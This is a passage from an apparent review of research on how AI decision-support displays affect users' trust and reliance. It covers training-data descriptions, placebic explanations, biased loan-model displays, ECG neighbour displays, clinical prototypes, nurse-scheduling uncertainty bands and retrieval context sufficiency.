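The groups in the experiment were small. The histograms and similar candidates always appeared together, alongside the accuracy figures, so either one might have had little effect alone. The similar candidates were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped to hide the unfairness. Correll and colleagues also did not test unfamiliar inputs, such as a candidate with an impossible grade. Input displays are meant to help people notice such problems, and these displays might have done so.

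### Describing the training data to users

Some designers describe the training data as a whole instead of showing where one case falls within it. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, designed a screen that describes how developers collected the data, which people the data cover, what the data are suitable for and what problems they have. They showed a version to 17 people and added detail in response to the comments. They then asked 27 others to read such descriptions for four imaginary systems.

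The descriptions for two systems, one that advised on bail and one that recognised facial expressions, contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples and a poor balance of race and gender. The other two descriptions, for systems that assessed university applications and identified speakers by voice, showed fairly balanced data. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the balanced data and 26.5 for the flawed data. People therefore seemed to respond to the content of the descriptions, although part of the gap may reflect their views on using AI for bail.

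Five of the 27 participants said that the mere existence of a description made them trust a system more, because they took it as a sign of openness. The other 22 said their trust depended on the content. Anik and Bunt had no comparison group without a description, and participants made no decisions with the systems, so the study can't show whether anyone trusted the systems the right amount.

Two participants with machine learning experience used the description as an input display, looking for people like themselves in the data to judge whether the system would work for them. One gave the example of a rejected applicant from India who learns that only 1% of the training data came from Indian applicants. It is useful to ask whether the data include enough similar people, but a percentage doesn't show how many there are. One per cent of a million cases is 10,000 people, while half of 60 cases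 is only 30.

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024), 39 people criticised an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected what they emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were and how useful they found the description. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), a summary of the project, adds that people given the questions and answers looked into what they already suspected and missed other problems. The summary gives no figures for this, but the risk is plausible for any display that hides details behind a button, because someone who doesn't suspect that a photograph is inadequate has no reason to open the details about it.

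### When a longer description feels like understanding

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2023) warned that descriptions of training data could do harm as well as good. For *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) then had 32 people read short or detailed descriptions, shown either all at once or in parts that opened on request. The detailed descriptions led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding. They also took more mental effort, but people still preferred them. Opening the parts on request did not reliably reduce the effort, though people felt that they learned more.

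The paper's abstract presents this as a reason to favour detail. Anik and Bunt (2026) are more cautious about the same results in their workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They are mainly concerned that people's ratings of their own understanding measure confidence, which can rise when understanding doesn't. Psychologists call this an illusion of explanatory depth. For example, a person may feel sure that they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to draw the chain.

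The researchers tried to test actual understanding by asking participants for each system's advantages and disadvantages and checking the answers. But people could draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts, and they could make a plausible criticism without understanding much. Participants also skipped parts of the detailed descriptions. If they looked mainly for facts that supported their first impression, a longer description gave them more to choose from.

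Mental effort was moderate, averaging 3.5 out of 7, so exhaustion from the detail isn't the concern. The short descriptions sometimes left readers uncertain, which Anik and Bunt consider a separate risk because too little detail can make a system hard to reason about. But uncertainty can also be the right response to a system with sparse or unsuitable data. The study doesn't show whether readers' uncertainty was useful doubt or confusion, because nobody had to make a decision that could turn out right or wrong.

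### Explanations with no content

People may respond to an explanation even when it adds no information. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the asker gave no reason, 94% if the asker claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

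*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people with a background in computing planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

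None of the people who received no explanation chose the salad. Four of the ten who received a real explanation chose it, as did four of the ten who received an empty one. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm had processed the data, although the app had told them nothing about it.

Each group had only ten people. Chance alone would put all four salad choices in the same group, either the one with no explanations or the one with empty explanations, about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations was that the recommended meal would give the best result since the algorithm had calculated it. Some participants may have chosen the salad because of that promise rather than the word "since". The choice also had no right answer, so the experiment measured compliance rather than bad judgement.

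A larger experiment found the opposite effect on behaviour. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants judged ten songs themselves, saw predictions from a pretend AI that was right half the time, and then had the chance to change their answers. Half the participants also saw a plausible explanation with each prediction. ChatGPT had written these explanations, and they were unrelated to how the pretend AI chose its answers.

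Fewer people followed the AI when they saw these explanations. Those who saw them criticised its performance more but reported trusting it more, although only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions (70% right compared with 63%), so its members may have had better reasons to keep their own answers. An empty explanation doesn't always persuade people, especially when they have already made up their minds and can see that its reasoning is odd.

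### Clearer displays of a biased model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a clear view of a bad model lowers people's trust in it. The 818 participants, few of whom were experts, saw a model's recommendations on seven loan applications, along with a display of how facts such as age, education and sex affected each recommendation. The model favoured men, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test.

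The researchers compared six existing displays and found that people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this, and comprehension had no measurable effect on trust once the researchers allowed for it. Each extra point on the comprehension test went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, each point of comprehension therefore went with about 0.63 fewer points of trust.

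One of the six displays showed a graph for each fact, plotting how the prediction would change if that fact changed. It ranked second to last for comprehension and first for trust. People had to work out from the graphs how much each fact mattered, and many didn't. The researchers then made a version that printed the size and direction of each effect when the user pointed at a graph.

Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. A difference of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. The drop in trust was appropriate because the model was biased and more people could see the bias.

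In another experiment, Kaufman and colleagues made one version of a display busier by adding graphs that appeared when the user pointed at a fact, and another simpler by removing the axes. With the busier version, people perceived less bias (by 0.27) and trusted the model more (by 0.20), but comprehension differed by only 0.07. A designer could therefore make a biased model look fairer by adding correct and apparently helpful graphs.

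These ratings depended on more than the display. People trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them one, a difference of 1.26, which was far larger than the effect of any design change. People's ratings of how well they understood the model were also a poor guide to their actual understanding, correlating at only 0.33 with their test scores.

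### How accurate information misleads

Correll and colleagues combined four techniques in their screens, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The other studies help separate the techniques' effects.

The first possible explanation is the amount of detail. People who face more detail than they can assess may accept that they won't understand it and go along with the result. This fits the rise in trust with longer descriptions and the effect of the busier loan display. But in the diet app, a single uninformative sentence seemed to be enough, so the amount of detail can't be the whole explanation.

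Details on a screen can also make a model seem authoritative. The bar exam screens named a prestigious university, called a single if-then rule an "AI system", and in two groups included a high accuracy figure. Everyone saw the university's name, so its effect is unknown. The accuracy figure was misleading because it had no comparison beside it. A reader who saw "93.7% correct" beside "passing everyone: 94.8% correct" would know that the model was less accurate than predicting that everyone would pass.

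Selective reporting leaves out facts that would change a user's mind. Correll and colleagues deliberately omitted measures that would have revealed how much the model depended on race and gender, but a designer could easily do the same by accident. For example, a gallery of similar cases usually shows their correct labels, because the training data contain them, but not the model's predictions for those cases.

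Finally, displays can give users false ideas about how a model works. The bar exam screens showed grades, test scores and family income, which implied that the model used them. One participant, a law student, objected that grades and class rank were imperfect predictors because people with low ones still pass. The criticism was reasonable, but the model used neither. Similarly, a skin app that marks a patient's age on a histogram implies that age affected the diagnosis. If the model uses only the photograph, users can't judge its answer from the patient's age, even if a typical age reassures them. The designer should leave that chart out or label age as a fact the model doesn't use.

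### Showing what the data do to the advice

Users are less likely to form a false theory about a model if they can see how a fact changes its advice. When the bar exam model predicts that a Black man will fail, the display could also show the prediction for a white man with the same record. Users would learn more from the change from "fail" to "pass" than from all the histograms. Kaufman and colleagues included a similar pair, a man and a woman who differed only in sex and received different recommendations. DITTO, a prototype for cancer doctors, also shows a comparison prediction beside the model's own.

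A gallery can do something similar by showing both the real outcome and the model's prediction for each past case. Suppose it shows four Black men with records like the candidate's, three of whom passed. Users who see only these varied outcomes may think the model assessed each man individually. If the display also shows that the model predicts failure for all four, users can see that it treats them alike and was wrong about three.

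An app that diagnoses moles could ask for a second photograph of the same mole and show both diagnoses. Gröger and colleagues found that such diagnoses often differ. If they conflict, the user can see that at least one must be wrong without having to understand a distance score. Matching diagnoses could still both be wrong, for example because the disease was missing from the training data.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. Printing the size of each effect improved comprehension in the loan experiment, but participants made no decisions that could have shown whether their judgement improved. The interactive tools that Liu and colleagues tested did not improve decisions, perhaps because people did not try the informative changes. A designer who chooses the comparison for users avoids that problem, but could choose one that makes the model look better than it is.

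### Labels and next steps

In their workshop paper, Anik and Bunt propose labels stating what an explanation cannot establish. A description of training data might carry a note that it helps people judge the data's coverage but can't show that any single prediction is correct or fair. For the skin app, the label beside a good familiarity score could read: "This photo resembles the ones the app learned from. The diagnosis may still be wrong." Such labels address the mistake people seem to have made with the bar exam model.

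They did not test these labels. The messages that helped in earlier experiments appeared for particular cases and told people which ones were unusual. A label that looks the same on every screen can't do that, and people may stop reading it. It could still prevent a false conclusion if it appears next to the reassuring score, where users are most likely to draw one.

Anik and Bunt also argue that an explanation should lead to something the user can do. An explanation that only informs may make people more confident but leave them no better option than accepting the advice. They suggest that designers check whether the screen shows at least one appropriate next step, such as looking at the relevant part of the data, reporting a concern or passing the case to a person.

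Suggesting the wrong next step could do harm. If the model never learned the disease, "Take another photo" would make the patient keep taking photos, and one might eventually pass the check by chance. "Show this to a doctor" would be the better instruction. Anik and Bunt left next steps out of their experiment to isolate the effect of detail, so suggesting them is a sensible proposal, but its benefit has not been measured.

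### Asking for the user's judgement first

There is better evidence for changing when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, in an experiment where 199 people made choices about food. One design asked participants to decide before they saw the suggestion, another showed it only on request, and another made them wait for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it.

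People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose displays by asking users which they liked would therefore tend to reject the ones that worked. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from these designs, on average, so those most inclined to accept advice without much thought may benefit least.

The apartment experiments also support having people answer first, since showing the model's weights did no measurable harm once people had made their own estimates. The Eurovision study is consistent with this, because its participants tended to keep their first answers. However, all of them answered first, so the study can't isolate the effect of doing so.

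de Jong, Paananen and Tag tried a milder way of making people think, which was to give only part of an explanation. In one experiment people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another they corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the effect varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people liked to think. For an input display, this might mean showing a patient the nearest training pictures and asking whether their own looks similar before revealing the distance score. That only makes sense if the patient can see the relevant differences.

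### Refusing to answer

A system can also abstain, giving no answer for an input it flags as inadequate. This keeps users from following wrong advice about that input. But abstention depends on the same detectors as a warning, and their mistakes do more harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 49 people with familiar pictures would get no diagnosis if each flag blocked the answer, while a warning would have let them see the diagnosis and decide how much to trust it.

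Withholding an AI system's answer improves decisions only if people do better without it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the AI was more accurate on short biographies than people working alone, so refusing to answer would have removed the better source. Refusing makes more sense when a doctor can take over, or when the right answer is not among the options the model can choose from.

If an app sometimes declines to judge a photograph, users may also assume that it has checked and approved all the others. None of these experiments measured that effect. Abstention would not have helped with the bar exam model, because its worst mistakes came from applying a bad rule to ordinary candidates, whom a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged.

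### Whether warnings just lower reliance on everything

Some warnings work only by making people distrust AI, so people reject good advice along with bad. Display A did this in the opening example, and a sceptic could object that these remedies do the same.

The experiments by DiSorbo and colleagues provide some evidence that the messages do not always work only by making people distrust the AI. Endorsements on familiar cases, which encourage people to rely on the AI, also reduced people's errors.

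In the loan experiments, Kaufman and colleagues also built a fairer version of their model, which recommended loans at similar rates to men and women, and to older and younger people. They explained it with the same clear display they used for the biased model. People perceived less bias in the fairer model (by 0.33 standard deviations) and trusted it more (by 0.44), so the clear display did not make people distrust every model equally.

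This still falls short of showing that the display helped them tell the models apart, because the researchers did not show the fairer model with an unclear display. What matters is the gap in trust between the two models under the clear display, minus the same gap under an unclear one:

(T_fair, clear − T_biased, clear) − (T_fair, unclear − T_biased, unclear)

A positive result means the clear display helps people distinguish the models, while zero means they would have noticed the difference without it. The experiment measured only the first bracketed term, and it measured trust rather than decisions.

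In support of the sceptic, some participants in the same study thought even the fairer model was discriminatory just because the display listed sex and age among the facts about an applicant. A skin app that prominently reports a missing age could similarly lead people to reject a sound diagnosis, even when the missing age made no difference to it.

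## Studies with professionals using prototypes

An experienced cardiologist may notice that a heart trace looks odd even when the software gives no warning. Professionals might therefore manage without an input display. Or they might benefit more than other users from a detailed one, because they can interpret it.

The evidence comes from four prototypes, three for doctors and one for the people who plan nurses' shifts. The studies were small, with between 11 and 25 people trying each prototype, and most asked participants to think aloud as they worked. Studies of this kind are good at finding difficulties but poor at measuring how common they are. If a difficulty affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

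1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A study with 14 participants has a 96% chance of revealing a difficulty that affects one user in five. But if four participants in a study of five do something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who would do it runs from 28% to 99%.

### Heartbeats beside similar heartbeats

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a line with a spike for each beat. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) built a display for a model that sorts single beats into four classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts above the heart's main pumping chambers), ventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts in those chambers), and a fusion of a normal and a ventricular beat. The model classified 98.3% of the test beats correctly.

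The display finds the 50 training beats nearest to the new one. A bar chart shows how many belong to each class, and a row of 50 coloured dots shows them in order of similarity. When the user selects some of the dots, the display draws those beats on top of one another. They look almost like a single line if their shapes match and form a tangle if they don't. An editor lets the user stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the new beat and see how its neighbours change.

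For comparison, the researchers built a second display that showed the predicted class and its probability and highlighted the parts of the beat that mattered most to the prediction.

Eleven physicians and three fourth-year medical students judged 12 beats with each of three displays. They used the highlights and the neighbours in random order, then the neighbours with the editor. The researchers chose the beats so that the model was wrong about four of every 12.

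One beat shows how the neighbours helped. Its correct class was supraventricular ectopic, but most of its neighbours were normal, so the prediction was "normal". A participant worked through it like this:

1. The bar chart showed mostly normal neighbours and some supraventricular ones.
2. The participant selected some of the normal neighbours. They had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike.
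3. The participant selected some of the supraventricular neighbours, which had no P-wave.
4. The new beat had no P-wave either, so it looked more like the second group.
5. The participant rejected the prediction and chose the correct class.

The bar chart alone would have supported the wrong answer. The participant avoided that answer by comparing the shapes, which only helps someone who knows that a P-wave matters.

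The highlights instead led some participants to justify the model's errors. One physician began to say that a beat was abnormal, saw that the model had wrongly classified it as normal, and then found reasons to agree, including the beat's small main spike. Seven of the 14 participants abandoned the right class in this way while using the highlights.

The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

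| | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |
| Difference | −9 points | 22 points | 17 points |

Participants accepted wrong predictions at least as readily as right ones when they saw the highlights. With the neighbours, they accepted fewer wrong predictions and no fewer right ones, as with display B in the opening example. In the bar exam experiment, by contrast, the people who saw similar past candidates agreed most with an unfair model. Those participants had no professional knowledge to compare the cases with.

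Suresh and colleagues report no significance test, and participants varied widely, with standard deviations of 23 to 27 points for wrong predictions. Participants who did not agree with a wrong prediction were often unsure and wanted more information, so the lower figure doesn't mean they found the right answer. The two displays also differed in more than the neighbours. The highlights came with one class and its probability, while the bar chart showed the rival classes too. A plain list of all four probabilities might have produced some of the same benefit.

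The model's mistakes were also far more common in the study than they would be in use. Among 1,000 beats like those in the test set, the model would be wrong about 17. If the study's rates held, physicians would accept about 12 of those mistakes with the highlights and eight with the neighbours. They would have to look at 1,000 sets of neighbours to avoid accepting four mistakes, which might be worthwhile for a dangerous arrhythmia but not for a routine check.

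### What the physicians did not suspect

The physicians used the neighbours well when they looked sensible. All 14 participants said they gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid beats varied a lot. Some could also tell worrying variation from harmless variation. One, for example, thought it reasonable that an untidy beat would have varied neighbours.

Participants found it harder to interpret neighbours that looked wrong. Only 2.7% of the examples were supraventricular beats, while 89.3% were normal. The model had not learned to separate the two classes well, and there were too few supraventricular beats to fill the list, so many of the neighbours shown were normal beats. Participants saw the poor matches but did not suspect that the training data contained too few good ones. They understood this at once when the researchers explained it after the session.

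Medical training doesn't cover this kind of fault. A physician can see that two beats differ but can't know how many beats of each class the developers collected. A line above the dots could give the proportion: "About 3 in 100 of the training beats were of this type." Suresh and colleagues also conclude that displays should show users how the training data divide among the classes.

The display also left out how far each neighbour was from the new beat. The researchers considered spacing the dots by distance, but decided that the distances would mean nothing to a physician and that the dots would overlap. Evenly spaced dots look the same for a common beat and a very unusual one, because the display always shows the nearest matches, however different they are. Physicians could partly make up for this by comparing the shapes of the beats.

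Participants did notice another problem with the input. Some neighbours looked almost identical but had different labels, and one participant asked what the labels had been based on. The people who labelled the beats had also seen the beats before and after each one, which were not part of the model's input. The input was sharp and contained everything the model required, but it lacked information that an expert would use. A score for blur or distance would not have revealed this gap, but seeing similar beats with different labels led an expert to ask about it.

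The editor had a smaller effect. Ten participants used it to test ideas. One thought the model had recognised a ventricular beat by its narrowness, so they stretched the beat. The neighbours became mostly normal, as the participant expected, which made them more confident in the prediction. But participants agreed with wrong predictions about as often with the editor (50%) as without it (48%). Five participants sometimes couldn't explain the changes their edits caused, and the students in particular often didn't know what to test.

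Such a test can also reassure people too much. If stretching a beat changes the model's answer in the expected direction, the model has responded sensibly to width, but it may still be wrong about this beat for another reason.

### A thumb and a second prediction

Planning cancer treatment is hard partly because the outcome may not be known for years. *DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts how a patient with a throat tumour would respond to treatment, including the chance of surviving for up to five years, and recommends whether to add chemotherapy or neck surgery to radiation. The system's models learned from data on 526 patients treated at one hospital between 2003 and 2013.

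The team had found that some clinicians trusted their own experience over any model, while others trusted the model even when its output made no sense. They wanted a display that would make the trusting clinicians pause without driving the skeptical ones away. They couldn't mark wrong recommendations, because nobody knows the right answer for a new patient. Instead, they added two other signs.

*Healthy skepticism in AI* describes the first sign, a yellow thumb icon that points up or down to show how much data supported the recommendation. The paper's first author, Elisabeta Marai, also worked on DITTO. The team considered written warnings and more prominent markers as well. They compare the warnings to the ineffective disclaimers beneath AI search summaries, and the more prominent markers hid the prediction.

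The second sign is another prediction. The main model's survival curve appears in purple, with a green curve beside it for similar patients. To estimate the effect of a treatment, the software works in three steps:

1. It finds the past patients most similar to the new one, using the features that a model of doctors' decisions has learned.
2. It keeps those whose estimated chance of receiving the treatment was close to the new patient's.
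3. It compares the outcomes of those who received the treatment with the outcomes of those who did not.

The second step matters because doctors may give chemotherapy to patients with worse tumours. Without this step, chemotherapy could look harmful simply because the treated patients were more ill at the start.

The doctor has a reason to look more closely if the two curves are far apart, but close curves are less reassuring than they look, because both come from the same 526 patients and share the same gaps. About 15% of the hospital's patients belong to ethnic minorities. If that share held in the training data, it included about 80 minority patients, split further by group, tumour and treatment. Both predictions could be wrong in the same way for a minority patient. The icon is meant to cover this situation, since it concerns the amount of data and not whether two models agree.

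The icon can reflect how many similar patients the hospital treated up to 2013, but not whether treatment has changed since. The thumb is also ambiguous because people use it to show approval. A doctor in a hurry could take a thumb pointing down to mean that the treatment is a bad idea, when it means that the recommendation has little data behind it. The words "Few similar patients" would be clearer, though they would take up slightly more room.

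The team showed an early version to 11 physicians who had not helped to design it, let them try it, and asked for their views. The team later evaluated the system by testing the models and conducting case studies with comments from clinicians. These methods can show whether doctors understand a display and find it acceptable. Researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without the thumb to learn whether it makes doctors reject weak recommendations.

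### Who opens a gallery

DITTO also has a gallery of similar patients, which shows their tumours, treatments and outcomes. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI*, the gallery was a favourite of the people who helped to build the system, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. In 2025, Marai's group noticed clinicians unconditionally trusting a digital twin (a simulation of a patient, like the one in DITTO) in cases where the team knew that some predictions were wrong.

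The article compares these users to people with a spam filter, who put up with its occasional failures or switch to another service rather than investigate how it sorts their mail. Similarly, the doctors who trust a model too much, and so most need the gallery, are the least likely to open it. The article concludes that the first sign of doubt must be visible without a click. An interactive display could then follow for anyone who wants to know more.

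This case rests on the researchers' own experience. They don't say how many clinicians ignored the gallery or how they established this, and they acknowledge that others' experience may differ. They also don't say whether the overtrusting clinicians were shown the thumb icon; if they were, it evidently wasn't enough to prevent overtrust.

The heartbeat study seems to contradict them, since its physicians readily explored the neighbours and benefited. But those physicians had agreed to spend about 52 minutes on the task, sharing their screens and explaining each decision to a researcher, and few doctors on a ward work like that. Even then, they did not usually open the editor when a beat's neighbours looked consistent, because they saw no need to check. They would therefore not usually have run this extra test on neighbours that were consistent but had the wrong label. This supports the argument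 that people investigate only after something has made them doubtful.

A prototype study can show what a display offers to people who use it, but it provides little evidence about whether people will use it. To find that out, researchers have to record what people click during ordinary work.

### A patient's most unusual features

Intensive care doctors treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues, often have to decide how much fluid to give. Too little can leave the blood pressure dangerously low, and too much can collect in the lungs. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four difficult cases from real records.

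Each doctor decided one case without AI and three with it, each using a different display. One display compared the patient with the 100 most similar past patients and listed the features on which the patient resembled them most and differed from them most. The second list is an input display that shows which features are unusual, not only how unusual the patient is overall.

For a patient the study called Deborah, the list of unusual features included a history of heart valve disease, a reason for caution with fluids because a weak heart copes badly with them. But a recent heart scan in the case notes had found no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the list spent extra time on this contradiction. They looked for other signs of heart trouble, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided that Deborah could take more fluid. None of the six doctors who worked without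 AI gave her more than a litre.

The display served its purpose by making these doctors look again at the patient. It did not show them whether to trust a recommendation, and their decision went against what the AI would have suggested. It is unknown whether Deborah would have been better off. Sivaraman and colleagues studied how doctors reason and did not score their decisions, and experts often disagree about fluids. The groups of five and six were also too small to rule out chance differences between doctors.

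The researchers observed no effect from the list of typical features. Doctors attended to a patient's unusual features and passed over the normal ones. This differs from the prediction experiments by DiSorbo and colleagues, in which an endorsement on familiar cases reduced errors. Lay participants could learn from those endorsements that a whole case was typical, which they might not have known, but a doctor learns very little from a list of three ordinary measurements.

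Several doctors wanted to see the unusual features only after forming their own view. When the display flagged one patient's heart rate as unusual, a doctor said they would first treat her as if it were normal, and think harder about it only if things then went badly or looked different. Intensive care team members liked the idea of something that would interrupt a faulty line of thought. A display could meet both wishes by staying closed until the doctor has entered a first plan, or by opening when a patient fails to improve. Both designs would also fit the evidence that people judge better when they decide before seeing advice.

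The study limited this display to the two cases for which the software had found at least two unusual features. The study can't show what doctors would do if the list of unusual features were empty or full of harmless ones.

### When there is too little data to answer

Two of the other displays in the sepsis study let doctors choose a treatment plan and see how similar patients had fared with it. If fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received the plan, the display gave no recommendation. This form of abstention frustrated some doctors because the plans with too little data were often the ones they thought promising. One said the display could have been the most useful of all, but "it just never really provided an answer".

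In four cases, a doctor also began to doubt the plan itself because the low numbers showed that few others had chosen it. One doctor, who wanted to stop fluids and give a drug to remove them, remarked that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another approach.

A low count can mean that experienced doctors avoid a treatment for good reason, that the treatment is new, or that patients like this one are rare. The first explanation is a reason for the doctor to reconsider the plan, while the other two are reasons to reconsider how well the data can be used to judge it. The count alone doesn't show which explanation applies, and the doctors in these four cases read it as a judgement by their colleagues. A designer who wants to warn that there is too little data should therefore say so directly, with a message such as "Only 6 similar patients had this treatment, too few to estimate the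 result."

### Uncertainty bands for nurses' shifts

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype for planning nurses' shifts at a hospital. It forecasts how much care patients will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be absent. The participants were 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts regularly, and four nurses.

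The forecast is a dark line. A paler band around it shows the range of values possible under the model, and a wide band means the forecast is uncertain. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tested whether people could read the bands, not whether the bands were accurate.

Participants used the forecasts without bands, with bands, and with bands plus a chart of how earlier forecasts had turned out. They answered questions such as which days had the least certain forecast. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of the days they named that were right) and recall R (the share of the right days that they named):

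F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If two days are correct and a participant names one of them and one incorrect day, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

| | No bands | Bands | Bands and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the least care needed | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Days with the most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most certain forecast of care | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
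| Least certain forecast of absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Participants could read the forecasts but not the bands, because many looked for a band's highest or lowest point instead of its width. Suppose the model expects 10 absences on Monday, with a band from 9 to 11, and 6 on Tuesday, with a band from 3 to 9. Monday's band reaches higher, but Tuesday's is three times as wide, so Tuesday's forecast is less certain. A participant who looked for the highest point would wrongly choose Monday as the less certain day. A note behind an information button explained how to read the width, but people made the same mistake after reading it.

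The bands also lowered confidence by about one point out of seven. Lower confidence on the uncertain days would be a good result, but participants couldn't identify those days, and their confidence seems to have fallen on all days, as reliance did with display A. The researchers can't confirm this because they asked about confidence only once per version. Confidence partly recovered with past forecasts, but the recovery was not statistically significant and may have come from practice, because everyone used that version last.

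Even participants who understood the bands wondered what to do about them. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" An experienced planner said a warning of uncertainty was not much use, but suggested planning for spare staff when absences are hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting such advice on the chart, and replacing the bands with coloured risk levels or a written warning when uncertainty passes a threshold.

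The bands also can't show what causes the uncertainty. A forecast may be uncertain because sick leave varies from day to day, or because some past records are missing. The prototype had no separate mark for missing data, so a planner who saw a wide band wouldn't know whether to arrange spare staff or look for missing records. One participant asked why the system could predict absences precisely on some days and not on others. Nine wanted the forecasts to come with reasons.

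The prototype also suggested changes to the shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. Most participants who engaged with the reasons liked them, but participants accepted about as many suggestions with reasons (4.5 of six) as without (4.4). Eye-tracking glasses showed that the median share of time participants spent looking at the shift plan fell from 71% without reasons to 64% with them, and they looked more at the suggestions. Planners would discover a wrong suggestion by looking at the plan, so the reasons may have replaced some checking. Three participants never noticed the reasons, although they were visible without a click, so users may also miss a warning displayed on the screen.

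### Whether expertise replaces a display

The heartbeat study gives the clearest evidence that expertise alone isn't enough. Its participants knew how to read a heartbeat, yet half of them had the right class in mind at some point before giving it up for the model's wrong one. Beats they could compare helped them stick to their own judgement better than highlights and a probability did.

But expertise did make the display readable, since most patients can't interpret a P-wave. The expertise also had to match the display. The shift planners rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5 on average, yet most couldn't read a prediction interval drawn as a band on a chart, because planning shifts doesn't teach that skill. The displays that worked best showed things that professionals already interpret every day, such as a heartbeat or an item in a patient's history.

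None of the four studies gave the same display to experts and lay people, so we can only estimate how much expertise helps. The closest comparison is between the physicians and the three students in the heartbeat study. The students were more likely not to use the editor because they couldn't think of anything to test, which fits the idea that a display with more options requires more knowledge.

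Professionals know what a heartbeat should look like, but more experience with patients won't help them learn which heartbeats the model was trained on. A skin app for dermatologists could therefore show a row of similar lesions and how many such lesions the training data contain.

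## Language models, where users cannot see the training data

The physicians in the heartbeat study could compare a new beat with training beats because the designers had those beats. A hospital or company that builds software on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can't show users the nearest training examples or measure the distance to them, because the training data are vast and mostly undisclosed. Some developers also withhold the probabilities that the model computes for each word.

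The input can be any text, including a question, a contract or ten pages of medical notes, so there are no fixed fields to check for blanks. Even a question in ordinary words can require information the model has no access to, such as the result of a patient's last blood test.

Users need to judge whether their question, the documents they attached and any passages the software looked up contain enough information to support an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that best match the question. It returns the best matches even if none of the documents contains the answer.

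### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. A search finds one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that mentions an award the film won in 2019. Both are relevant, but neither gives his birth year. If the second passage instead gave Bong's birth year as 1969, the two together would be sufficient, although neither would be alone.

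*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient context for a question if the question has an answer that is plausible given the information in them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A second sentence saying that he took a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

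The definition doesn't require A′ to be true. If a passage gives the wrong birth year for Bong, the context still counts as sufficient. A display based on this definition could show users whether the documents answer the question, but not whether they are accurate.

Measures of relevance can't replace it. Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words appeared in a passage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, this count scored 0.993 at separating answerable questions from unrelated ones, but only 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the same passage. Detectors of unfamiliar pictures also miss subtle mismatches, though they catch obvious ones. A tick labelled "relevant sources found" would appear for the *Parasite* question even if the birth year were missing.

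### What models do when the passages fall short

Joren and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 115 difficult questions with passages. People had judged the passages insufficient for 52 of the questions. The last two columns of the table show how often each model was wrong when it chose to answer.

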